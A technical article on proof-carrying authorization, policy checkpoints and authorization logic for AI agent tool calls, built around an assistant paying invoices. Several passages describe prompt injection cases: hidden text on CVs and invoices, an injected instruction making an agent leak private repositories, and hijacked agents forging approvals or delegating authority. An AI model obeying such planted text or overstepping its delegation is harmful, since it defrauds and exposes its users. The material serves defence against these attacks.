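# Proof-carrying authorization and machine-checkable justifications for AI agent tool calls

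## Tool calls, permissions and requests that bring their own proof

Proof-carrying authorization is a method of access control in which whoever makes a request supplies a formal proof that the system's rules allow it, and a small program checks the proof before the request runs. Security researchers developed the idea in the late 1990s for requests from people and ordinary programs. It has drawn new interest because AI agents now send emails, move money and change files on people's behalf, and there has to be a way to decide which of those actions to allow.

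### Agents and their tool calls

An AI agent is a large language model given an objective, a set of tools and the access rights to use them. The model only produces text, so to act it makes a tool call, which is a structured request to run an outside operation that includes the tool's name and arguments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model receives a list of tool definitions and emits a call, the host (the program that runs the model) executes it, and the result goes back into the model's text, where it may influence the next step.

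Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for listing and calling tools. Under its specification, each tool has a name, a description and a schema of the arguments it accepts, and the model can call it without a person choosing it first. In an example published with the protocol's July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a client program calls a tool named "search" with the single argument "otters". The message also includes the protocol version and the client's name, but nothing that shows whether anyone wanted the search.

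Suppose that Ana lets an assistant of this kind pay her company's invoices. It may pay at most 500 euros on any one invoice and 2,000 euros in a month, and only to suppliers that the finance office has approved. An invoice arrives from a firm called Acme, and the assistant sends the bank's payment tool this call:

```
pay(recipient = "Acme", amount = 480, currency = "EUR")
```

Should the bank run it?

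### How text can redirect an agent

Before making the call, the assistant read the invoice, which came from outside the company. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview, and the model follows it. Similarly, a line of white text on Ana's invoice might send the 480 euros to a different account. A model receives its instructions and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next, so no firm boundary separates the two. Databases once had a similar problem, which engineers fixed with query formats that never treat data as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models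 may never get an equivalent fix. He calls them "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning privileged programs that an outsider can trick into using their privileges on the outsider's behalf.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. About 3 percent of the attempts succeeded, 8,648 in all. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models resist better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, which show no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0 percent success rate after fifteen attempts on a more general test, compared with 5.5 percent for its predecessor.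 Even low rates are a concern when an agent can make payments, because a fraudster can send the same invoice to ten thousand companies. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary by Arzu Abbasova for the London defence think tank RUSI, considers who should bear the loss when someone tricks an agent into paying a fraudster.

Besides injection, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) considers plain mistakes and conflicts of interest, such as a hired shopping agent that favours its provider's own products. The bank cannot distinguish these cases from the call alone, and it would be better off not having to. David C, approaching the problem from the engineering side, similarly recommends putting the main effort into safeguards outside the language model that limit what the whole system can do.

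### More authority than the task needs

In access control, a principal is a person, organisation, program or key that can make statements and grant or hold permissions. Ana, the finance office, the bank and the assistant are all principals. Authentication establishes which principal sent a request. Authorization determines whether that principal may have the requested action carried out. A system can authenticate every request correctly and still do little to check whether it is authorized. Uchibeke (2026) writes in *Before the Tool Call* that agents have "passwords but no permission slips".

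Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out the principle of least privilege, which says that a program should hold only the privileges its job requires. Current practice falls far short of this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to the code-hosting site GitHub. To summarise the open issues of one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. A common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. In one reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. Some bank customers go further and give agents their own usernames and passwords, CBS News reported in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank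 accounts* (October 2026), following Axios.

Carelessness explains some of this, but the work itself also encourages broad permissions. The coding assistant's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires write access. An owner who grants little must keep approving extensions, and the Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts. Perhaps most of those requests were harmless, but users who didn't read the prompts could produce the same figure.

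An owner also cannot fix the right set of permissions once and for all, because an action that suits one task may go beyond what another requires, as *SkillScope* (2026) points out for the add-on skills that agents load. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that may have good reason to let an agent read, export and delete records, although a request to show last month's records justifies only reading them. It proposes letting the user's request narrow the standing permissions but never widen them.

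### Scopes and arguments

Much of the excess comes from how web services express permission. OAuth, the usual standard, lets a user authorize an outside program to act in their account without giving it the password. The program receives an access token with one or more scopes, each a fixed permission such as "read contacts" or "transfer". *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a scope specifies the operation but not its details, so it can allow "transfer" but can't restrict the program to "transfer 100 dollars to Bob". In the paper's simulated attacks, which kept the same tool but changed the amount or the recipient, every altered call passed a scope-based check.

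*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, an extension from the internet standards body IETF, lets a program request permission for something as specific as "transfer an amount of 45 Euros to Merchant A", which plain scopes cannot express. Sharma and colleagues reply that each call then needs its own permission, which brings back the stream of prompts. Finer scopes don't help much either. Amounts, recipients and dates multiply into an unmanageable number of combinations, and some arguments do not exist until the task is under way, so nobody can write a scope in advance for "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase".

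Their own system has each server work out from the user's written task which call it should receive. For example, if the Citi balance is returned as 400 dollars, the server accepts a payment of 100 dollars but rejects one of 101. In their tests, the system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 hostile calls. A server can therefore check a call's arguments as well as the tool being called. However, this design still uses a language model to translate the task into a formal expectation, and it assumes that the user wrote the task unambiguously.

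Ana's rule differs because it stands from month to month and covers invoices she has not yet seen. Madhira (2026), in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, describes a business equivalent, which allows orders of up to 2,000 dollars each but no more than 50,000 dollars in a week. Madhira complains that existing frameworks offer no common way to evaluate such limits across organisations. The weekly limit is awkward to check because it depends on a running total that no single call contains.

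### A checkpoint for every request

A policy is a set of formal rules that fixes which requests are permissible. Ana's fits on a few lines:

```
permit pay(recipient, amount) if
    amount <= 500
    and spent_this_month + amount <= 2000
    and approved(recipient)
```

A policy engine is a program that evaluates a request against such rules and itself decides whether to allow it. Its decision matters only if the agent cannot bypass it. Security engineers call a checkpoint that every request must pass a reference monitor, and they usually cite Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, for the idea. The classic requirements are that the monitor intercepts every access attempt, cannot be tampered with, and is small enough for people to examine thoroughly. Surapani and colleagues place the checkpoint for agents at the tool call, so that each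 action gets its own decision instead of relying on a broad grant made at the start of a session.

The checkpoint also needs facts, and it should not accept them from the agent without support. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guardrail system for agents, the host intercepts each call, treats it as untrusted data and derives the relevant facts from the service's own records. If the model repeats an injected claim that the customer already approved, the claim has no effect on the decision. The system also records an accepted call before the tool runs, so that an agent cannot repeat a single-use operation while its outcome is unknown. Ana's bank needs a similar precaution. If the month's total is 1,300 euros, one payment of 480 brings it to 1,780, which is within the limit. Two such payments sent at the same instant would each pass the check, but together they would bring the total to 2,260, which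 is over the limit.

Uchibeke offers some evidence that a checkpoint outside the model can still stop attacks when the model itself has been manipulated. In a live test with a $5,000 bounty, people trying to manipulate an agent succeeded 74.6 percent of the time under a permissive policy, and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. The median decision took 53 milliseconds. However, the two policies differed in strictness, and the comparison doesn't show how much useful work the restrictive one would have refused.

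Some of the facts come from other principals, so the bank uses digital signatures to check that those principals really stated them. A signer computes a signature from a statement using a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly that statement. Verification fails if even one digit has changed. A valid signature does not prove that the statement is true. In these proofs, a credential is a statement signed by a principal. The finance office might sign "Acme is an approved supplier", and Ana might sign the rule that sets the assistant's limits.

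### Finding a proof and checking one

Someone still has to show that the credentials add up to permission, but it need not be the bank. A proof is a derivation in a formal system, and a program can check every step. Checking a proof is often far easier than finding it. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm on paper that 83 times 97 is right. Ciliberto and colleagues compare this to the difference between solving a puzzle and checking a solved one. They connect it to the P versus NP question in computer science, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

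Because of this asymmetry, the requester can do the hard part, finding a proof, without being trusted. The assistant can search by any method, including a language model, an automated prover or guesswork. The checker is a program that does not search for proofs but accepts or rejects them, regardless of where they came from. If a hijacked assistant sends a faulty proof, the checker rejects it. Proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof of its own safety, divides the work in the same way.

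Proofs bring almost no benefit in the Acme example. The proof needs two numerical comparisons, the finance office's signed statement, and a rule about whose statements to trust, since the bank should not accept Acme's own assurance that it is approved. A policy engine could check all of this instantly. The case for proofs is stronger when permission depends on a long chain of delegations across several organisations, or when the rule concerns everything that might happen once a call runs. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that a policy engine can enforce only rules simple enough for it to decide at the time of the request. A proof checker can enforce any precisely stated rule, provided the requester can find the proof.

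### Three answers to one payment

The bank could settle the assistant's request in any of three ways:

- The bank's policy engine decides. The assistant sends the bare call, and the engine looks up the month's total and the list of suppliers and applies Ana's rule.
- The assistant shows a signed permit, for instance "pay Acme 480 euros, once", with the finance office's signature. The bank verifies the signature and the terms, and relies on the finance office to have applied the rule.
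- The assistant shows a proof. It sends the credentials and a derivation from them to "this payment is permitted", and the bank's checker goes through the steps.

The permit has a long history. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary already defines a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right of access. Real systems mix the three. Uchibeke's system, for example, gives each agent a signed "passport" listing its spending limits, and a policy engine checks every call against them.

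A certificate here means any evidence that travels with a call, such as a signature, a record of an earlier approval or a proof. The finance office's signature on a permit shows that the office agreed to the payment, but not whether the payment was within Ana's limits. A certificate's value also depends on who checks it and whether everything else the check relies on is working. A flawless derivation is of little use if the bank's figure for the month is out of date. The policy itself may also be wrong. Sharma and colleagues remark that a limit of 500 dollars does not entitle an agent to pay 499 when its user asked it to pay 100. Similarly, Ana's assistant could produce a perfect proof for its 480 euros even if Acme's invoice was for 408.

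## Proof-carrying code: an untrusted author and a small checker

The idea of sending a proof along with a request comes from research on operating systems. The core of an operating system, called the kernel, has unrestricted access to the computer's memory, and some jobs, such as packet filtering, run much faster inside it than outside. A network monitor may need only the traffic for one service, so it gives the kernel a short routine that checks each incoming packet and passes on only those the monitor needs. An error in that routine could overwrite any part of the kernel, and the routine's author may be careless or hostile.

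In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed proof-carrying code as a solution. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy. A program called a verification-condition generator turns the routine into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the routine is guaranteed to obey the policy. The routine's author finds a proof of the formula and attaches it to the code. The kernel checks the proof once and can then run the routine any number of times without further checks.

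### From a program to a formula

The safety policy starts from an imaginary processor that executes the same instructions as the real one, a DEC Alpha, but tests every memory access first. Loading from address a requires the condition rd(a), meaning that a is readable, and storing to a requires wr(a), meaning that a is writable. If a condition fails, the imaginary processor gets stuck. A program is safe if it never gets stuck. The real Alpha doesn't make these tests, so the code's author has to prove in advance that all of them would succeed.

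The generator works out what this requires by going through the program backwards. At each instruction, it updates a formula that says what must be true for the rest of the program to run safely:

- At the final return, the formula is whatever the policy demands at the end, which may be nothing.
- A load from address a adds the condition rd(a), and a store to a adds wr(a).
- An addition replaces the target register in the formula with the sum that it will hold.
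- A branch produces two conditions, one for each direction the program could take.

In Necula and Lee's worked example, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word. A user's code may read both but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. The kernel puts the tag's address in register r0 before it calls the code. The policy expresses this as a precondition, which the kernel guarantees:

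```
r0 is a valid 64-bit value
and rd(r0) and rd(r0 + 8)
and (if memory[r0] is not 0, then wr(r0 + 8))
```

The user's program has seven instructions and adds 1 to the data word if the tag allows it. For this program the author must prove the following:

```
for every value of r0 and every state of memory,
if the precondition holds, then
    rd(r0 + 8) and rd(r0 + 8 - 8)
    and (if memory[r0 + 8 - 8] is not 0, then wr(r0 + 8))
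```

A reader can see that the eights cancel and that the precondition already contains every part. A formal proof must justify even the cancellation, because 64-bit arithmetic wraps around at its upper limit. The cancellation rule applies only if r0 is a valid 64-bit value, so the precondition states this.

The kernel produces the formula itself by running the generator on the code it received, then checks that the attached proof proves that formula. If someone alters the code on the way, the formula will almost certainly change and the old proof will no longer prove it. The kernel accepts altered code only if the proof is still valid for it, in which case the altered code is safe too. A digital signature doesn't guarantee this, and Necula and Lee point out that people can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

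Their checker was about five pages of C. They wrote the proofs in a formal language in which checking a proof amounts to type checking, the routine test a compiler uses to reject code that adds a number to a name. The example's proof took 1.4 milliseconds to check.

### The packet-filter experiment

For packet filters, the policy let the code read only the packet and a small scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. The code also had to leave certain registers alone and could only jump forward, so it always finished. The policy did not require a filter to select the right packets, so a filter with the wrong port number would pass.

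Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language, the readable form of machine code. IP, ARP and TCP in the table are network protocols.

| Packets accepted | Instructions | File size with proof (bytes) | One-time check (milliseconds) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
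| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Necula and Lee ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded on a busy university network and compared proof-carrying code with three other ways of running untrusted code. The BSD Packet Filter (BPF) interprets each filter and checks every memory access at run time. Software fault isolation inserts checks into the machine code. The third method uses a safe language, Modula-3, and a trusted compiler.

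The proof-carrying filters were the fastest, running about ten times as fast as BPF and about 25 percent faster than filters with inserted checks. Checking the proof took time first, so the TCP filter overtook BPF only after 1,200 packets, Modula-3 after 10,500 and software fault isolation after 28,000. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so 28,000 packets took about half a minute.

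Finding the proofs was harder. It took 5 to 10 seconds per filter with a theorem prover that Necula and Lee call "a toy", and sometimes the prover got stuck until a person supplied a missing fact about arithmetic. Loops were harder still, because the code's author must state a condition that holds on every pass through the loop. Necula and Lee wrote these conditions by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine that ran twice as fast as the kernel's own version. No program can find a proof for every safe piece of code. But an author who gets stuck can insert a run-time test before a doubtful step, and then needs to prove only that the step is safe when the test succeeds.

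In eBPF, Linux's current system for kernel extensions, the kernel analyses the code itself instead of checking a proof from the author. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax* (2025) proposes going back to a safe language, this time Rust, with some run-time protection for properties such as termination. But weaker forms of proof-carrying code are common. The textbook chapter *Proof-Carrying Code* includes among these the verifiers for Java programs, which use type declarations in the untrusted code to make checking easier.

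### A false rule in SpecialJ

A system's trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for its security guarantee to hold. For proof-carrying code, this includes the checker, the generator and the rules that proofs may use. The trusted base grew considerably when Necula, Lee and others extended the method to Java in SpecialJ. In *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, Wu, Appel and Stump (2003) counted about 26,000 lines of trusted code in SpecialJ, of which 23,000 were in the generator and only 1,400 in the proof checker. A bug in the generator could make the system accept a valid proof of the wrong formula.

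Another 700 lines held typing rules, which are general facts about how programs lay out data in memory. Under one rule in Necula's 1997 version of the method, if x is the address of a pair, then location x holds the first item and location x + 1 holds the second. Such rules make proofs much shorter, but the designers had justified them by hand, and the checker accepted them without checking.

Christopher League, Zhong Shao and Valery Trifonov found that one of SpecialJ's rules was false. It concerned method calls. Each Java object has a pointer to a table of its methods, and the call `x.toString()` compiles into three steps:

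```
table  = x.table
method = table.toString
call method(x)
```

The last step passes x to the method so that it can use x's data. *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure* (League, 2002) shows that passing a different object, y, can be unsafe. SpecialJ's types recorded an object's declared class, but x and y can share a declared class and still hold different kinds of data. For example, suppose x contains the address of an array, and its method writes the number 42 into that array, while y has an ordinary integer in the same position. When the method receives y, it treats the integer as an address and writes there, so an attacker who chooses the integer can choose which part of memory to overwrite.

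The rule omitted a simple condition, which League stated in a later talk, *Typed compilation of objects* (2003). The object passed to a method must be the one from which the program selected the method, or at least have the same class at run time. The error went unnoticed for more than three years, perhaps because a properly working compiler always passes the right object. The checker could have worked flawlessly throughout, because each step of a derivation can apply the rules correctly even if one of the rules is false.

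### Appel's foundational version

Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, had already proposed removing both the generator and the typing rules from the trusted computing base. His system starts from higher-order logic, a standard logic in which one can build up most of modern mathematics, and adds a few axioms of arithmetic. It then defines each machine instruction as a relation between the state of the computer before and after. For an instruction that loads a word from address a into register i, the definition is roughly this:

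```
new register i = old memory[a]
and all other registers and all of memory stay the same
and readable(a)
```

The last line comes from the safety policy. If a is not readable, the definition allows no next state, even though a real processor would carry on. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state, wherever in memory the program is loaded. The author proves this directly about the machine code, which makes a generator unnecessary.

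Authors can still use typing rules, but they have to prove each one from the definitions of the instructions. A false rule such as SpecialJ's would have no proof. An author can also supply typing rules that the host's designer never thought of, as long as the proofs come with them. Appel, Michael and colleagues write in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* that the user then has to trust only the logic, the definition of safety and the checker. The definition of safety depends on a correct description of the processor.

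Wu and colleagues put the total at 2,668 lines, about a tenth of the earlier figure. The checker took 803 of those lines, and the description of the Sparc processor's instructions took 1,465, more than half the total.

This approach made proofs much larger. In the early prototype, a proof could be 1,000 times the size of the program, compared with about four times in one of Necula's compact formats. Wu and colleagues reduced the proof size by having the program's author first send a set of type-checking rules with a proof that they are sound. Once the checker accepts the rules, each program needs only a small amount of extra evidence. This change added 366 lines to the trusted code. The approach also took a great deal of human work, and Appel's group had already written about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proofs by 2001.

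Other researchers sought a compromise. *A Gradual Approach to a More Trustworthy, Yet Scalable, Proof-Carrying Code* (2002) aimed to keep the original design but prove its rules sound. In *A Sound Framework for Untrusted Verification-Condition Generators* (2003), Necula and Schneck let the untrusted author supply most of the verifier, so that only a small part needed to be trusted.

### From machine code to tool calls

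Researchers soon tried the idea on requests as well as programs. The web page for Appel's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* project at Princeton University lists proof-carrying authentication as a related side project.

Some of the method applies directly to Ana's assistant and its 480-euro payment. The bank, like the kernel, should itself work out what needs proving from the call it received. Otherwise a hijacked assistant could attach a valid proof about a 48-euro payment to a call for 480 euros. Adding a run-time test can also work. An assistant that cannot prove a hotel will charge at most 200 euros could instead send a booking that goes through only if the price is 200 euros or less, provided the hotel's system supports this.

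The speed argument for proof-carrying code does not apply to tool calls. A packet filter runs thousands of times after one check, but each payment is a new call that needs its own proof. A delay of a few milliseconds also matters far less for a payment than for a network packet. The case for proofs on tool calls therefore depends on rules that a policy engine cannot decide.

The biggest difference is in what the host can see. The kernel has the whole program in front of it, and the processor's manual says what every instruction does. A call such as `pay("Acme", 480, "EUR")` contains only a name and three values. Its effects depend on software at the bank, and if Ana's company checks the call before sending it, the company cannot inspect that software. The bank might charge a fee, or a second attempt after a lost connection might pay Acme twice. The proof therefore needs a tool model, which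 is a formal description of what the tool may do when called. The statement to be proved changes accordingly:

- For a program, the author proves that from every starting state that meets the precondition, each step of the code obeys the safety policy.
- For a tool call, the requester proves that in every situation consistent with the known facts, each outcome that the tool model allows obeys the policy.

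The second statement is only as reliable as the model. Suppose Ana's limit of 500 euros includes fees, and the bank charges a 5-euro fee that the model leaves out. The assistant could then give a valid proof for a payment of 498 euros that costs the company 503. Appel's system needed a model too, but an incomplete one was harmless, because the system treated any instruction missing from it as illegal. A host can similarly refuse calls to any tool that has no model, but this does not help if the model describes a tool wrongly. An accurate model can also become wrong, because a bank can change its software overnight, while a processor's instructions stay the same once the chip is in the machine.

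The facts also come from more sources. The kernel makes its precondition true itself by putting the right address in r0 just before it calls the code, but the bank relies partly on what the finance office tells it. A proof about the payment therefore has to keep track of who stated each fact, which proofs about machine code never had to do.

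## Authorization logic: who said what, and whose word counts

An authorization logic is a formal logic for reasoning about who said what and whose word counts for which permission. The classic one comes from the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) described the theory and the system they had built on it, used by 50 researchers at the company's laboratory. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) gave the mathematics in more detail.

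On a single computer, the operating system tracks which user started each program. A server on a network receives only messages, which may have passed through several machines that its owner trusts to different degrees. Authorization logic lets the server work out whose request it has received and whether that is enough to grant it.

### Says, speaks for and controls

The logic adds three expressions to the usual "and", "not" and "if":

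- "A says s" means that principal A has made the statement s, or that one can proceed as though A had. The statement may be a fact, such as "Acme is an approved supplier", or a request, such as "pay Acme".
- "A speaks for B", in symbols A ⇒ B, means that whatever A says, B says too. A key speaks for its owner, for example, and a member may speak for a group.
- "A controls s" is short for "if A says s, then s". It expresses trust in A about s.

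"Ana says s" does not by itself make s true. A bank that wants to get from one to the other needs the extra premise that Ana controls s. The main rules are these, with → for "implies":

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | (A says s) and (A says (s → t)) → (A says t) | A says whatever follows from A's own statements. |
| Logical truths | if the logic alone proves s, then A says s | Every principal says the theorems of logic. |
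| Speaking for | (A ⇒ B) → ((A says s) → (B says s)) | If A speaks for B, A's statements count as B's. |
| Control | (A controls s) and (A says s) → s | If A has the last word on s and says s, then s holds. |
| Hand-off | (A says (B ⇒ A)) → (B ⇒ A) | A can appoint anyone to speak for A. |

The two papers share three authors but differ on hand-off. Lampson and colleagues adopt it for every principal. They reason that B could ask A to repeat each statement, so letting B speak for A changes little, provided A is competent and reachable. Abadi and colleagues do not make it a general rule, because it can go wrong when A is a group.

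Principals can also be combined into a joint principal, "A ∧ B", which says something only if A and B both say it. A company could have its bank trust "Ana ∧ Finance" on payments above 10,000 euros while trusting neither alone.

### From a signature to a premise

People cannot make statements to a computer directly. Their statements arrive over some channel, such as a keyboard line or a network connection, and Lampson and colleagues treat channels as principals too. For signed messages, the channel is a key. When the bank has verified the signature on a statement s with the public key K, it adds one line to its premises:

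```
K says s
```

The cryptography ends there, and the logic takes this line as given. It names only a key, so the bank still has to find out whose key it is. The usual source is a certification authority, an organisation that vouches for the owners of keys. If K_ca is the authority's key and K_ana is Ana's, the bank reasons as follows:

```
K_ca says (K_ana speaks for Ana)     verified signature
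K_ca speaks for Ana                  the bank's trust in the authority
K_ana speaks for Ana                 by speaking for, then hand-off
```

The middle line places a lot of trust in the authority. Anyone who stole its private key could certify a key of their own and act as Ana, or as any other customer the authority vouches for.

### The Acme payment, line by line

Ana's standing rule for her assistant now becomes a statement that she can sign. In it, `pay(r, a)` on its own means that the bank should pay a euros to r:

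```
AnaRule: for every recipient r and amount a,
    if Assistant says pay(r, a)
    and approved(r)
    and a <= 500
    and spent_this_month + a <= 2000
    then pay(r, a)
```

The 1993 logic has no "for every" of this kind. Garg and Pfenning, in *Non-Interference in Constructive Authorization Logic*, include it in theirs, which dates from 2006. Suppose the bank has already looked up the three keys and that the month's total stands at 1,300 euros. The whole derivation takes sixteen lines, of which the first nine are premises:

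```
 1. K_ana says AnaRule                  Ana's signed delegation
 2. K_fin says approved(Acme)           finance office's signed approval
 3. K_asst says pay(Acme, 480)          assistant's signed request
 4. K_ana speaks for Ana                key lookup
 5. K_fin speaks for Finance            key lookup
 6. K_asst speaks for Assistant         key lookup
 7. Ana controls AnaRule                bank's rule
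 8. Finance controls approved(Acme)     bank's rule
 9. spent_this_month = 1300             bank's ledger

10. Ana says AnaRule                    from 1 and 4, speaking for
11. AnaRule                             from 10 and 7, control
12. Finance says approved(Acme)         from 2 and 5, speaking for
13. approved(Acme)                      from 12 and 8, control
14. Assistant says pay(Acme, 480)       from 3 and 6, speaking for
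15. 480 <= 500 and 1300 + 480 <= 2000   from 9, arithmetic
16. pay(Acme, 480)                      from 11, 13, 14 and 15
```

The proof removes Ana's "says" at line 11 and the finance office's at line 13, because the bank has a rule that trusts each of them on the matter in question. It never removes the assistant's "says", because the bank does not trust the assistant about payments. Line 14 only meets a condition that Ana set.

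Lampson and colleagues suggest writing such derivations into the audit log to record exactly why the system granted each request. An auditor who objected to the Acme payment could then see which premise was at fault.

However, the derivation doesn't account for time. Abadi and colleagues state that their logic doesn't cover timestamps or show that a message is fresh. If the month's total had been 500 euros, someone could have sent the same signed request three times, and the bank could have derived a payment each time before the monthly limit stopped the fourth. In practice, the request needs a serial number that the bank accepts only once. Garg and Pfenning mention another possibility, linear logic, in which using a premise can consume it. They expect the logic to be easy but enforcement to be hard, because the bank would have to use up the credential and make the payment in a single step.

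### With one credential missing

Without line 2, the finance office's approval, the bank can still derive lines 10 and 11, so it accepts Ana's rule, and it can still derive lines 14 and 15. But it cannot derive line 12, or line 13, which depends on it. The bank therefore cannot apply Ana's rule, because the condition `approved(Acme)` remains unproved.

A hijacked assistant might try to supply the missing approval by signing `approved(Acme)` itself. The bank would verify the signature and derive "Assistant says approved(Acme)", but it could not derive `approved(Acme)` from that, because it has a premise that Finance controls approvals and none that Assistant does. A signed assurance from Acme would fail for the same reason.

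The failure does not show that Acme is unapproved, because the approval may be sitting in a mailbox. This makes rules with "unless" risky. If Ana had allowed payments to any supplier unless the finance office had blacklisted it, an attacker could get a payment through by keeping the blacklisting from the bank. Garg and Pfenning advise against negation in policies for this reason, since a statement on a remote machine may go unnoticed. Abadi and colleagues had met the same difficulty with groups, where a missing membership certificate can't prove that someone isn't a member. The monthly total is safe to use only because the bank keeps the complete record itself.

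### Passing the task to a second agent

AnaRule is a restricted delegation, as it covers one kind of request and sets conditions on it. Ana could have saved herself the trouble by signing "Assistant speaks for Ana". The Acme payment would go through just as well, provided the bank trusts Ana on payments from the account. The difference becomes clear when the assistant passes the job to a second agent, Helper, which another company runs:

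```
a. Assistant speaks for Ana                  Ana's blanket delegation
b. Assistant says (Helper speaks for Ana)    signed by the assistant
c. Ana says (Helper speaks for Ana)          from a and b, speaking for
d. Helper speaks for Ana                     from c, hand-off
```

Helper can now order a payment of 90,000 euros, or appoint a third agent on the same terms. Ana has never heard of Helper, and hidden text in an invoice might have led the assistant to sign line b. Garg and Pfenning leave blanket delegation out of their logic because they consider it a security risk. Blanket delegation covers every kind of statement, including kinds the person delegating doesn't know about. If the bank starts offering loans next year, Helper will be able to take one out in Ana's name.

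Under AnaRule, the assistant has much less authority to pass on. It can sign "Helper speaks for Assistant", and if the bank accepts hand-off, Helper's request for 480 euros counts as the assistant's and the payment goes through. A request for 900 euros fails the 500-euro limit, whoever makes it. The restriction therefore limits the damage but does not control who holds the permission. If the bank does not accept hand-off, the derivation stops at "Assistant says (Helper speaks for Assistant)", but the assistant can still sign each of Helper's requests itself. Rejecting hand-off therefore only assures the bank that every payment passed through the assistant, which could have refused it.

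If a bank's decision depends on which agents passed a request along, the request must name them. Abadi and colleagues write "B for A" for B acting on A's behalf. "B for A" says s if B says that A says s and A has delegated to B. (Their formal definition uses an imaginary server that certifies delegations. Nobody has to run it and, as they note, nobody can attack it.) The assistant's requests then come from "Assistant for Ana", and Helper's from "Helper for (Assistant for Ana)". In their access-checking method, an entry on the bank's list matches only chains of the same length. A bank that lists only "Assistant for Ana" therefore refuses Helper's requests, but it could add a separate entry for Helper with a limit of 50 euros.

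Ana can also narrow her own authority before she delegates. In both early papers, a principal can act in a role, such as "Ana as invoice payer", and the bank can give that role fewer rights than Ana has. An agent that speaks only for the role cannot gain her other rights.

Delegations also need to end. In the system that Lampson and colleagues built, they typically expired after 30 minutes unless renewed. At login, the user signed a long-lasting delegation that was valid only with short renewals, which the workstation signed using a temporary key. The workstation deleted this key when the user logged out, so it could no longer renew the delegation. The same arrangement would suit an agent given one task, with the host deleting the key when the task is done.

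### Axioms that leak authority

In the Acme derivation, the bank accepts Ana's rule first and applies it afterwards. Sometimes the reasoning has to take place inside another principal's statements. Garg and Abadi, in *A Modal Deconstruction of Access Control Logics*, use the example of an administrator who controls whether a system deletes a file. The administrator says that if Bob says to delete it, the system should, and Bob does say so. To get from there to the administrator saying "delete the file", one must first establish that the administrator says that Bob said it. An extra axiom provides this step:

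```
s → (A says s)
```

Under this axiom, every principal says everything that is true, not just the theorems of logic. It looks harmless, because agreeing with the truth should give nobody any new power. But Abadi, in *Calculi for Access Control*, points out what follows if the underlying logic is classical, meaning that every statement is either true or false:

```
(A says s) → (s or (A says false))
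```

Suppose A says s. If s is true, the right-hand side holds. If s is false, then "not s" is true, and by the axiom A says "not s" as well. A has then said a contradiction, from which everything follows, so in this logic a principal that says one false thing also says everything else.

Suppose an assistant requests only a payment of 900 euros to Acme, Acme is approved, and the month's total is 1,300 euros. Either the bank should pay 900 euros or the assistant says every statement, including `pay(Acme, 480)`. Ana's rule permits the 480-euro payment when the assistant requests it. The bank can therefore prove "pay 900 or pay 480", although Ana's rule does not permit the first payment and nobody requested the second.

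Garg and Pfenning keep the axiom but use a constructive logic. This logic does not assume that every statement is either true or false, and a proof of "s or t" must contain a proof of one of them. The argument above then fails where it splits into two cases. A principal can still contradict itself and so say everything, but from "Assistant says false" the bank cannot conclude "false" or that Ana says anything new. It believes the assistant only on matters where it already trusted the assistant.

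A constructive logic only partly solves the problem. If the policy contained a prohibition from which the bank could prove "not pay(Acme, 900)", the axiom would make the assistant say that too. This would contradict the assistant's own request, so the assistant would again say everything, including a request for 480 euros. That is another reason to write policies without negation.

Hand-off can leak authority in either kind of logic. Suppose the finance office is a group and each clerk speaks for it, so any clerk can approve a supplier. A clerk signs "my cousin speaks for Finance". Since the clerk speaks for Finance, Finance says it too, and by hand-off the cousin can approve suppliers. Abadi and colleagues left hand-off out because of this problem with groups. A bank that follows them can still adopt hand-off for Ana alone by adding the premise that she controls who speaks for her.

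### Whose statements can matter

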